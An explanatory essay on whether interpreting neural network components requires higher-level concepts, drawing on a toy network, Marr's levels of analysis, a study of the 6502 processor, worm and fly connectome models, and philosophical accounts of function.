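# Does Interpreting the Parts of a Neural Network Require Concepts Such as Features and Tasks?

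## What does it mean to interpret a component of a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by multiplying and adding numbers. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets those numbers by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Developers can observe how the resulting system behaves, but they mostly do not understand its inner workings. The field of interpretability tries to explain what such systems have learned. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define mechanistic interpretability, a branch of this field, as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

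Researchers who have a neural network's files can read every number in it exactly, for any input. Neuroscientists have nothing comparable for a human brain, though they have complete wiring maps of a few very small nervous systems. Researchers disagree about whether a complete record of these numbers can explain an artificial network without higher-level concepts, such as "edge", "subject of the sentence" or "carried digit", that describe what its parts are for. Barez and colleagues use "concept" to mean a distinct unit of information that one can recognise again in different contexts. It need not have a name in any human language.

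### A network of eight numbers

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. Call the inputs x₁ and x₂, and let each be 0 or 1. A hidden unit, or neuron, multiplies each input by a number, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- output = h₁ − 2h₂

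The weights are the numbers that stay the same for every input. This network has eight: the four 1s that multiply the inputs, the constants 0 and −1, and the 1 and −2 that multiply the hidden units in the output. (Many texts list the constants separately, as biases.) Activations are the values that h₁ and h₂ take on a particular input.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Output with h₂ held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
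| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A component is any part of the network that someone chooses to study. It can be one of the two hidden units or a combination of them. Suppose the property of interest is "exactly one input is on". Neither hidden unit tracks it, since h₁ is above zero for three of the four input pairs and h₂ only for the pair 1, 1. The combination h₁ − 2h₂ tracks it perfectly. This combination is a direction in activation space, the space with one axis per hidden unit. A property that a network represents, whether as a direction or in some other way, is called a feature. Researchers working on large networks often prefer directions to neurons because, as Barez and colleagues explain, single neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human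 observer.

Attention heads are components of transformers, the networks behind most of today's language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of words or word pieces and keeps a separate list of activations for each position. An attention head carries information from one position to another. If x₁ belonged to one word and x₂ to the next, no hidden unit at the second word could add them until a head had carried x₁ there. A head that put all its weight on the first word would deliver x₁ unchanged, and one that split its weight evenly between the two words would deliver the average of x₁ and x₂, which is 0.5 for the inputs 1 and 0. Each head, like each layer of neurons, adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which supplies the input to later components.

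A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a given behaviour. Definitions differ on whether a circuit must be made of features. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes circuits as features linked by weights, whereas *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) requires only that a circuit be a part of the network's computation that is causally responsible for a behaviour.

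Researchers establish which components are causally responsible for an output by intervening on them. Ablation removes a component or replaces its activation with a neutral value. Holding h₂ at 0 changes one of the four outputs, from 0 to 2, as the last column of the table shows. The choice of neutral value matters, because holding h₂ at 0.25, its average over the four input pairs, makes all four outputs wrong. Patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Inserting h₂ from the pair 1, 1 into a run on 1, 0 lowers the output from 1 to −1, a value that the intact network never produces on these inputs. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of patching activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" to see whether the answer changes from Paris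 to Rome. The test identifies the components behind the difference between the two answers but misses whatever the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

The experiments show that h₂ is causally relevant, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish this from a component's causal role, because the same effect can fit several accounts of what the component does. In the toy network, h₂ fits two such accounts. If the inputs are the switches at the two ends of a staircase and the output is the lamp, lit when exactly one switch is up, then h₂ is the correction that turns the lamp off when both are up. If the inputs are instead two binary digits to be added, then h₁ is the total, h₂ is the carry, and the output is the digit that stays in the column, since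 one plus one in binary is 10. The eight weights and every entry in the table are the same under both interpretations.

Even the description "h₂ is active when both inputs are on" relies on an assumption about the inputs. When the inputs are 3 and 0, h₂ is 2, although one input is off. The description "h₂ is active when the inputs sum to more than one" covers that case too. The two descriptions agree when each input is 0 or 1, so whether the difference matters depends on which inputs the network will receive, which we can't determine from the weights alone.

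A sceptic can correctly reply that someone with only the eight numbers could still work out that h₂ measures the excess of the total over one and that the output subtracts twice this excess. This description mentions neither lamps nor digits, but it is still a thin functional description because it selects a quantity (the total) and a threshold as the things worth mentioning. Anyone can make that selection at a glance in a network with eight numbers, but working out how to make it is most of the problem in a network with billions.

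### The cash register

The standard way to classify such descriptions comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one must understand an information-processing device to understand it completely, and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

The level of computational theory concerns what the device does and why. A cash register adds, and Marr took the rules of shopping to establish that addition, rather than multiplication, is the right operation: buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately, and returning an item should cancel its price. The level of representation and algorithm concerns how the register adds. It might use Arabic numerals, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying whenever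 a column comes to more than 9. It could also use Roman numerals, but the procedure would be much harder. The level of hardware implementation covers the wires and transistors. A child who adds on paper may follow the same procedure as the register with quite different equipment.

These are levels of analysis and have nothing to do with size. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, warn against confusing them with levels of organisation, on which a whole ranks above its parts. They also complain that most commentators keep Marr's "what" and drop his "why", which requires looking outside the mechanism at its surroundings. In the toy network, the "why" is the ambiguous part. The weights are the implementation, and "Form the total, and subtract two if it reaches two" is the algorithm, which both stories share. Only the computational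 theory differs, and one has to know what the network is connected to in order to choose between lamp and column digit.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply the three levels to language models, though not everyone accepts that all three are needed. A computational claim would be that the model completes sentences grammatically. An algorithmic claim would be that it first finds the subject, then determines whether the subject is singular or plural, then picks the verb form. Their example of an implementation claim is that a certain set of neurons encodes the number of the subject. Although this last claim is about implementation, it requires the concept of a grammatical subject.

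### The olive pitter

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives a more everyday example. Someone who finds an olive pitter in an antique shop may not be able to make sense of it until they learn what it is. They can then see, in the passage reproduced in *Top 20 Steven Pinker Quotes*, that the ring holds the olive and that the lever drives an X-shaped blade through one end and pushes the pit out of the other. Knowing the device's purpose changes none of its physical measurements, but it shows which ones matter more. The diameter of the ring matters because an olive has to fit it, while the polish on the handle does not matter.

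Pinker was writing about the human mind and natural selection. Benzon (2023) applied his example to language models in *Mechanistic interpretability is necessary, but not sufficient, for understanding how LLMs work*. He was responding to a description of mechanistic interpretability as matching low-level components to pieces of human-understandable algorithms and then working upward. Benzon agrees that finding the components is essential but doubts that researchers can then work upward from them. He compares this to trying to infer from a catalogued heap of a cathedral's stones, beams, hinges and coloured glass that the building will have flying buttresses.

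His short post offers analogies and doesn't examine any network. The cathedral analogy is the weaker of the two because a network's weights also record how the parts connect. A fair comparison would be a complete survey of the standing building. The pitter analogy is also limited, because somebody designed the pitter to remove pits, but nobody designed h₂ or its counterparts in a trained model to do anything. A network component's "purpose" can only mean its functional role, which is what it contributes to something the whole system can do.

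One can also start from the parts and work out the purpose. McGill News (1998) reports a lecture in Montreal at which Pinker brought out an olive pitter and reasoned this way. One notices the rings and the lever, guesses that the device takes seeds out of something, tries cherries, finds them too small, and then confirms the guess with olives. Pinker already knew, though, what it is to take a seed out of a fruit.

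### Three jobs and three claims

Interpreting a network involves decomposition, description and validation, which Sharkey and colleagues present as the steps of reverse engineering. Decomposition means picking out the parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) observes that neurons, parameters and attention heads often fail to correspond to meaningful roles, so the architecture's own divisions are not a reliable guide. Description means proposing what each part does. A good description covers both what activates the part and what follows when it is active, which for h₂ are "the total exceeds one" and "the output drops by twice the excess". Validation means testing the description's predictions. Sharkey and colleagues insist that a description is a hypothesis until it has made correct predictions, and they think the field has too often treated hypotheses as conclusions.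 For example, given the inputs 3 and 0, "both inputs are on" predicts that h₂ will be inactive, while "the total exceeds one" correctly predicts that it will be active.

Some researchers instead begin with a concept, such as grammatical number, and look for components that correspond to it. Sharkey and colleagues describe this as finding components for given roles, as opposed to finding roles for given components. It is often called the top-down approach, and starting from the parts is called bottom-up.

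The assertion that interpretation requires higher-level concepts can likewise mean things of very different strength:

- **The convenience claim.** Concepts help people communicate a result that they could in principle state in numbers alone. Hardly anyone would deny this.
- **The role claim.** Without concepts above the level of weights and activations one cannot state what a component does at all, however much time one has.
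- **The priority claim.** The relevant concepts must be in hand before the inspection starts, or the inspector will not recognise what is there.

People who argue about whether concepts are "needed" often have different claims in mind. The role claim can be true even if the priority claim is false, since one might arrive at the right concept by studying the parts, as Pinker did in Montreal. Sharkey and colleagues mention an intermediate case, a small transformer that had learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, like the hours on a clock) by a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers knew the task beforehand but understood the algorithm only in retrospect, so the example supports the priority claim at Marr's computational level and counts against it at his algorithmic level.

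The answer may also depend on the step of interpretation. A purely mathematical criterion might be enough to divide a network into parts, but it is much harder to see how one could describe what a part does in purely mathematical terms. Validation falls somewhere in between, because the measurements are numbers but the prediction being tested comes from a description.

In practice, few researchers confine themselves to weights and activations. "Feature", the field's most common word for what it looks for, is a functional term. He and colleagues use it for meaningful and interpretable representations, such as an edge detector in a vision model. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it. Sharkey and colleagues concede that no one has yet found a satisfying formal definition. In either usage,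 a researcher who reports a feature is saying what some pattern of numbers is about, and so is using at least one higher-level concept, whether it came from the network or from the researcher.

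## What have complete maps of brains and chips revealed about function?

Researchers have complete or nearly complete records of the parts and connections of an old computer chip, a worm and a fruit fly. If concepts served only to communicate results, such records would be enough to work out what the parts do.

The chip is the clearest case because engineers designed it and already know what its parts are for. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagined a group of neuroscientists who come across a computer. One measures voltages across the motherboard, and others map the heat each part gives off. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers with hammer damage and finds that those with faulty video share damage to the video card. The findings are correct, but the group never learns how the computer works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist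 Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a version of this thought experiment on a real processor.

### A processor studied as if it were a brain

The processor was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical chip ran Atari's video game console. An earlier project, Visual6502, had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and reconstructed the connections among 3,510 transistors, the chip's switches. A simulation based on this reconstruction was accurate enough to run commercial games and generated about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording therefore had the chip's full wiring and activity, and they could alter any transistor.

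They used three games as the chip's "behaviours": *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They simulated ten seconds of each, which gave more than 250 frames per game. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and lacked the hardware for a joystick, so each behaviour was a game starting up.

Jonas and Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to see whether any of them led towards the account of a processor that computer science undergraduates learn, which was their standard for success. In that account, the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by sending the contents of two registers (small stores inside the chip) to a unit that adds them. That unit contains one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

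They started with the wiring. They had developed an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections, and they applied it to the region of the chip that holds three of the registers. It separated transistors that store a state in time with the chip's clock from those that mostly invert a signal and those that connect the registers to a shared data line. These groups reflect real differences in how the transistors are used, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the grouping did not reveal the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions.

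Jonas and Kording then disabled the transistors one at a time, by fixing each in the "on" state, and checked whether each of the three games still drew its first frame. Disabling 1,565 of them made no difference, and disabling 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped exactly one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) No transistor specialises in a game, although the reasoning common in lesion studies would label some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". The transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would carry over to other games. The experiment measured causal relevance very cleanly but still gave a misleading picture of functional roles.

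Neuroscientists also describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which plots how often it fires against some property of the stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness. Jonas and Kording show five of these, none of which plays a direct part in setting the pixel's brightness. They suspect the relationship arose because both brightness and the chip's activity differ between stages of a game.

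Measurements on groups of transistors looked much like recordings from brains. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet the group as a whole was far from independent. Neuroscientists have also reported this pattern in neural tissue. Averaging activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms that differed from place to place, but these were by-products of the computation. Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps predict the future of another, did somewhat better, correctly identifying the registers' effect on the accumulator, the register that collects results. However, it failed to detect the influence in the opposite direction in *Pitfall*, and in *Donkey Kong* it falsely indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

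The most successful analysis used a form of dimensionality reduction to approximate the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of a few underlying signals. Jonas and Kording used six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals inside the chip whose purpose they already knew. One of the six followed the clock, another the clock's opposite phase, and a third the signal that switches the processor between reading and writing memory. The method therefore found real variables, but Jonas and Kording could label them only because they knew the 25 signals. They add that even the labelled results offer little insight into how the processor handles information.

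### Objections to the processor study

Starting a video game is a poor choice of behaviour to study because it uses a large part of the chip. Jonas and Kording concede that the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had performed the same arithmetic operation at every step. This limits what the study can prove about the methods. But anyone who isolates an arithmetic operation must already suspect that the processor does arithmetic. The same difficulty arises with animals, because even their simplest behaviours combine many processes. This is one reason Krakauer and colleagues want neuroscientists to analyse behaviour before they look for its mechanism.

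The 6502 also differs from a brain. It is deterministic, and a small team designed it in a few years, whereas brains evolved and are noisy, highly parallel and full of spare capacity. In *Neurobiological reduction*, Parker (2022) cites the study as evidence that reductive methods fail even on real integrated circuits, but he also thinks biological findings have undermined the comparison between living cells and circuits. For example, some enzymes act on many different substances, and gene expression is partly random.

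These differences don't make the methods reliable. Jonas and Kording point out that most of them should make the chip easier to analyse than a brain, and Parker shows how lesions can mislead in a nervous system too. If a second neuron can take over when an experimenter silences the first, the first looks unnecessary even though the circuit normally relies on it. In one of Parker's simulated circuits, an interneuron inhibits an output neuron, so stimulating the interneuron lowers the output. When feedback is added, so that the output neuron also excites the neuron that drives them both, the same stimulation makes the output oscillate.

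Artificial networks fall between the chip and the brain, because we can inspect them as completely as the chip but nobody designed them as a set of named modules. The study is good evidence that certain methods can produce plausible but wrong descriptions of a system even when every part of it can be inspected. It gives no reason to expect a trained network to contain anything like registers and adders.

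One can also object that nobody in the study tried to read the circuit diagram as an engineer would. Brown retells an essay by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. In Brown's version, an engineer can understand the radio just by tracing its components and drawing the circuit. This is a strong argument for starting from the parts, although the engineer can do this only because they have already learned what circuits do.

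Jonas and Kording's list of what would have helped includes control over the exact code the processor was running, and methods that search for hierarchical structure or compare several processors. They think the most obvious help would have been better theory, since a researcher who knows that microprocessors contain adders can look for one. They conclude that neuroscientists using current approaches would fail to understand the processor, but leave open that other approaches could succeed. A search for hierarchical structure might isolate an adder that nobody expected, which would count against the priority claim. But whoever found it would still need the concept of addition to say what it was, as the role claim holds.

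### The worm with 302 neurons

Neuroscientists have had a nearly complete map of one animal's nervous system since 1986, when J. G. White's description of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a microscopic roundworm, was published. The hermaphrodite has 302 neurons and the male has 385, according to *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*. Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011) explain in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* that the original reconstruction, made from electron micrographs, left a large gap in the connections of the nerve cord that runs along the belly. They expected wiring diagrams to be necessary for understanding how nervous systems function, but perhaps not sufficient.

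Researchers can identify the same neurons from worm to worm, so they can use the map, or connectome, to propose what a neuron does and then test the proposal. The wiring also predicts some features of activity. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes experiments in which highly connected "hub" neurons were strongly associated with correlations across the whole brain, and inhibiting several hubs disrupted those correlations. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, used newer and more complete maps of both sexes to divide the network into ten communities of closely connected cells, which he matched to broad categories of behaviour.

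But Emmons reports that the functions of many of the worm's neurons are still unknown and that the circuits behind its behaviour have not been fully described. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, a 2026 paper, treats the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

Missing data explains much of the difficulty of inferring function from a wiring map. *Optimal synaptic signaling connectome for locomotory behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans* points out that biologists knew the worm's precise wiring but not the type of signalling at its synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. Suppose we knew that h₂ in the previous section's small network connects to the output with a strength of 2, but not whether the connection excites or inhibits. With the wrong sign, the output for the inputs 1, 1 would be 4 instead of 0, and the network would no longer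 detect whether exactly one input is on.

A wiring diagram also leaves out the properties of the neurons themselves. *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models with generalization capability for non-spiking neurons* points out that worm neurons behave in many different ways, but most models of the worm give them all the same dynamics because biologists lack the necessary measurements for most of them. Chemicals released outside the synapses also change how neurons respond, and the diagram does not show these either.

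The map also doesn't show what the worm's tasks are. Emmons could match his ten communities to categories of behaviour only because other biologists had spent decades watching worms and experimenting on them. When nobody knows what a neuron contributes, biologists have no known behaviour against which to check a guess about its missing properties.

The worm is therefore weaker evidence for the role claim than people sometimes assume. A sceptic can say that the worm's map failed to yield the behaviour because it was an incomplete physical description. The descriptions of artificial networks and the 6502 have no such gaps, so the chip is the better comparison.

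### What went into the fruit-fly models

Studies of the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, have produced much better predictions, and in each case the researchers supplied functional information along with the wiring.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the pathways the fly uses to detect motion. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They took the connections and synapse counts from the connectome, and the sign of each connection (excitatory or inhibitory) from other measurements. They assumed that neurons of the same type share their properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers. They set these by training the network on video sequences to estimate optic flow, the pattern of movement across the visual field, without using any recordings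 of neural activity. The functional information they used was therefore the task and which cells receive light.

The study compared predictions from 50 trained versions of the model with 26 earlier experimental studies. Some neurons in the fly's eye respond more to light increasing and others to light decreasing. The median prediction across the versions was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference was known from experiments, and the single version that did best on the task got 30 right. The models also correctly predicted that cell types T4 and T5 detect moving bright and dark edges.

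Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled the fly's whole central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, without training the model. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when it reaches a threshold. Predictions of the chemical each neuron releases determined whether its connections were excitatory or inhibitory, and the model has one free parameter, the strength of a single synapse. The functional information concerned the model's inputs and outputs. Earlier work had identified the neurons that taste sugar, water and bitter substances, and a motor neuron, MN9, that lifts the fly's proboscis to feed. Shiu and colleagues activated the taste neurons in the simulation and observed which other neurons fired and whether MN9 was among them.

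Of the model's 164 predictions that could be tested, 91% agreed with experiment, but many of these came from an easy test. Researchers activated 106 cell types in living flies to see which ones made the proboscis lift. The model predicted that 11 would, and 10 of those did, along with 4 that it had missed. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106, but predicting "no" every time would have been right about 92. Without this screen, the model's accuracy was 84%.

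The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e inhibits feeding, and an experiment confirmed it. Biologists had thought these neurons attract flies to weak salt. Shiu and colleagues then applied the model to grooming, starting from 147 neurons that sense movement of the antennae. It recovered members of every cell class that earlier experiments had placed in the grooming circuit. It also predicted that one subgroup of the sensory neurons would not strongly activate a key cell despite connecting to it directly, and recordings confirmed this. The model's failures involved inhibitory neurons, which have nothing to suppress when the model's neurons are silent by default, and a neuron that probably releases chemical modulators.

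Other researchers have inferred functions from the fly's wiring without simulating a whole circuit. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicts that six cell types in the optic lobe help the fly to see form, and that they encode the local orientation of what it sees. *Connectomes*, a review of the field, describes a prediction that has since been tested. Researchers saw in the wiring that eight neurons connect to the giant fibre, a cell in the fly's escape circuit, and predicted that they would influence escape. Later experiments found that activating these neurons made the giant fibre more excitable. Seung relied on what biologists already knew about how neurons can encode orientation, and the escape prediction relied on what they knew about the giant fibre's function.

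### Language models as readers of the connectome

In August 2026, Yin and Cardona automated this kind of reasoning in *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs*. The fly's brain has about 9,000 cell types, and their software could extract a function from the published literature for only 411 of them. To infer a cell type's function, they gave a language model a description of that type's connections, including how strongly sensory neurons and cells of known function affect it, directly or through intermediate cells. They added short accounts of what the cells of known function do, but withheld any account of the type in question.

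The accuracy test used 488 cell types with known functions. A second model converted each inferred description and each published one into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings received similar lists. On average, an inferred description was closer to the published description of the same cell type than to those of other types. The median difference in similarity was 0.088, on a scale where 1 means identical. The same kind of test on automatic and human summaries of the literature, using a smaller set of cells, gave a difference of 0.125.

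These figures show that the inferences carry information, but not what share of them is correct. Yin and Cardona acknowledge that they haven't systematically checked whether similar lists indicate the same function or only the same general subject. Their most concrete success is a visual cell type called LoVPN. The language model inferred that it responds to visual objects mainly when other senses are quiet. A study that came out after the model's release found that LoVPN responds more strongly to light in flies without antennae. However, this is only one cell type, and Yin and Cardona found only one such study to compare with.

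### Taking the functional information away

Two of the fly studies directly tested how much the functional information contributed. Lappalainen and colleagues built versions of their model that kept the full connectome but had random values in place of the trained ones. These versions still accurately predicted whether a neuron responds more to light increasing or decreasing, but they were poor at predicting which neurons detect the direction of motion. Wiring with the right signs was therefore enough to predict the first property, while predicting the second also required training on a task. The detailed wiring mattered too, because trained models predicted neural activity poorly when they included only which cell types connect to which.

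Yin and Cardona removed the accounts of known functions from their prompts and replaced the names of all cell types except the one being studied with dummy names. For 77% of the cell types, the inferred function became less similar to the published one. The inference for CB0499, a neuron that helps to trigger feeding, became a vague account of signals from the left side outweighing those from the right, and it named no particular sense or movement. T4 still received a good description, but the language model had probably read about this famous cell type in training. In a second control, they kept the functional accounts and disguised every name, including that of the cell type being studied. The results stayed close to those of the full prompt, so the functional accounts mattered far more than the names.

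Methods that use no functional information can still find structure. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* recounts that mathematical analyses of the worm and fly connectomes have "rediscovered" several circuits that biologists already knew. As with the clock signal in the 6502, the analysis picks out a group of cells or a pattern of activity, and a researcher recognises it from earlier work. If nobody recognises a group, the reason its cells belong together remains unknown.

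Researchers do not have to measure the function of every part, though, because the wiring lets them infer some functions from others. The 50 trained models of the fly's visual system had the same connectome and the same task, yet they differed in how they represented T4c, a subtype of T4 that responds to upward motion in real flies. T4c preferred upward motion in one cluster of models, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preference in a third. The clusters' average errors on the task were almost equal, at 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the models whose T4c matched the real one, those models also gave the right preferences for Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that feed into T4c.

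Predicting how neurons will respond, as the fly models do, is unnecessary for artificial networks because a researcher can read the responses directly. But the researcher lacks an equivalent of the sugar-sensing neurons or MN9 inside the network. A language model's inputs and outputs are words, so we know what they represent, as we do for the fly's inputs and outputs. In a large network, many layers of computation separate these from a component in the middle. The fly studies suggest that having a few components with well-established roles in between would make the others much easier to describe.

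## Why do neuroscientists say function must be described first, and does that hold for artificial networks?

Researchers gave the fly models functional information before the models predicted anything, and some neuroscientists think their whole field should work in this order. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) argue that neural experiments go best when researchers have already broken an animal's behaviour into component operations, and that explanations of neural results depend almost entirely on concepts from the study of behaviour. The first argument is a version of the priority claim and the second is a version of the role claim, which their reasons support much better.

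### One behaviour, many circuits

Different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and a single circuit can take part in several behaviours. Brains are also capable of activity that plays no part in natural behaviour, so an experimenter who trains an animal on an artificial task may be studying activity that the animal never uses elsewhere. Krakauer restated the argument in 2026 on Jim Rutt's podcast, in *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, comparing such tasks to hammering in a nail with a phone.

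The clearest example in the 2017 paper is how a barn owl in the dark works out whether a sound comes from its left or its right. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Jeffress proposed that signals from the two ears travel along fibres that delay them by different amounts, and that they meet at a row of cells, each of which fires only when both signals arrive together. A sound from the left would then activate the cell at which the extra delay on the left signal cancels its head start, so which cell fires indicates where the sound came from. Experimenters later searched the owl's brain for these delay lines and coincidence detectors, and largely confirmed the prediction. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and circuit.

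Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anatomy and recordings alone would have produced such a rich explanation. That is plausible, but the gerbil also shows the limits of studying behaviour. Someone who knew only that both animals can locate sounds could not have known that they do it differently. Krakauer accepts this, and told Rutt that once researchers have candidate algorithms, they can use neural data to choose between them. Interpretability researchers often use the same fact to argue for looking inside first. As *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* points out, they reason that many algorithms can perform a task, so success at the task does not reveal which one a model uses.

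The fact that one circuit can serve several behaviours is better evidence for the role claim. A neuron in the motor cortex may be active when a person moves a finger, makes a fist or moves an arm. A researcher can't say what the neuron contributes without saying which movement it contributes to. But the example doesn't show that the researcher must study the movements before recording from the neuron.

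### What an intervention leaves out

Krakauer and colleagues argue that a researcher can know which conditions are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour and still be far from knowing the rules needed to program a robot to perform it. This is their answer to an objection many neuroscientists would raise, that they can now establish causes as well as correlations by switching circuits on and off.

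Their example is the slowness of movement in Parkinson's disease. Loss of dopamine causes it, and medication that raises dopamine partly and temporarily reverses it, but these facts don't explain why less dopamine should make someone slow. Patients might slow down to stay accurate. Mazzoni, Hristova and Krakauer (2007) tested this with behavioural experiments and concluded that patients had instead lost some of their unconscious motivation to move fast. Later experiments on mice found cells whose activity tracks the vigour of a movement, and suppressing those cells reduced vigour. The idea of vigour as something an animal sets according to effort and accuracy came from the human work.

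Researchers can hide the lack of such an idea by their choice of verb. After showing that a change to circuit X changes behaviour Y, they may conclude that X "underlies", "mediates" or "is involved in" Y. Krakauer and colleagues call these filler verbs, adapting a notion from the philosopher Carl Craver. Such verbs sound like explanations but only repeat the causal result. In the small network with hidden units h₁ and h₂, "h₂ underlies the detection of exactly one active input" adds nothing to the observation that ablating h₂ spoils the detection. "h₂ measures how far the total exceeds one" is more informative because it lets us predict the value of h₂ for inputs nobody has tried. Krakauer and colleagues also list "encodes" as a filler verb, but it can be informative if the writer says which quantity a component encodes and how later components use it.

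In the 2026 interview, Krakauer also warned against what he calls double dipping, in which researchers use a word for what the whole animal does to describe the neural data as well. Nobody says that the motor cortex is moving, although it helps to control movement. The mistake is easier to make with psychological words, and Krakauer considers "representation" the worst case because researchers use it at both levels. Mirror neurons, for example, fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another monkey do so, and some researchers inferred that the neurons understand the other monkey's intention. Krakauer and colleagues object that no separate behavioural experiment had shown that the monkey understood anything.

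This warning is compatible with the claim that neural explanations need behavioural concepts, as the owl shows. No single coincidence detector locates a sound. Each one fires when two signals arrive together, and that is its role in the explanation of how the owl locates sounds. The explanation uses a behavioural concept to describe what the whole animal can do, and separate descriptions for the parts that contribute to that ability.

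### Does the study of behaviour have to come first?

Krakauer and colleagues say that neural work is best done after behavioural work "in most cases", and one of their own examples is an exception. Before he proposed his levels of analysis, Marr thought that studying the circuitry of the cerebellum could reveal how animals learn from errors. A lot of later research took this approach and made considerable progress. Behavioural experiments then showed that people who adapt to a disturbance, such as a rotated view of their own movements, combine learning from errors with reinforcement learning and deliberate strategies. The mixture depends on the instructions and feedback, and can look like error-based learning alone. So studying the circuit revealed a real process, but could not show how much of the behaviour that process explained.

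Starting with a behaviour does not guarantee success either. Weakly electric fish generate an electric field and sense their surroundings through distortions in it. Biologists first studied how two fish avoid jamming each other's signals, and for a long time they tested the fish with distortions that covered the whole body. Fish treat such distortions as communication, whereas prey distorts only a small part of the field. After researchers measured how the fish catch prey and began using local distortions, they discovered that the hindbrain filters the two kinds of signal differently.

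Krakauer's reasons for putting behaviour first are mostly about efficiency. Someone who runs also breathes, swings their arms and has a beating heart, so a researcher who records neurons without knowing which of these matters will find correlates of all of them. He thinks there are few good examples of neuroscientists recovering an algorithm by starting from the tissue. He regards a connectome as a library to consult once one has a hypothesis, and he answers "Maybe" to the suggestion that patterns in the wiring could prompt hypotheses. This is reasonable advice about how to study a brain, but it doesn't show that no other order can work.

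### Function as contribution to a capacity

The role claim has a more general argument behind it, which doesn't depend on how hard brains are to study. In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed an account of function that applies to any complex system. In slightly simplified form, a component x has the function of doing F in a system s, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to do G, if:

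- x is able to do F in s, and
- the analysis explains how s can do G partly by citing x's ability to do F.

The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helps explain how the body circulates blood, so on Cummins's account, pumping is the heart's function relative to circulation. Some rival accounts define a part's function as whatever natural selection preserved it for. Cummins's account does not depend on why the part exists, which makes it easy to apply to trained networks, whose parts nobody designed individually.

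The account also allows too many functions. Every transistor in the 6502 processor contributes to the chip's capacity to warm the air, and relative to that capacity they all have the same function. Nothing in the wiring makes computing a better capacity to explain than heating, so the researcher has to choose.

Craver applied Cummins's idea to mechanisms. In his view, to describe a component's role is to show how its activity fits with the other components' activities to produce some phenomenon. The phenomenon also determines which parts belong to the mechanism. For example, the casing of the 6502 belongs to the mechanism by which the chip sheds heat but not to the one by which it adds. Krakauer and colleagues rely on a similar definition from the philosopher William Bechtel, who describes a mechanism as a structure that performs a function by virtue of its parts, their operations and their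 organisation. They conclude that the notion of a mechanism itself requires higher-level concepts.

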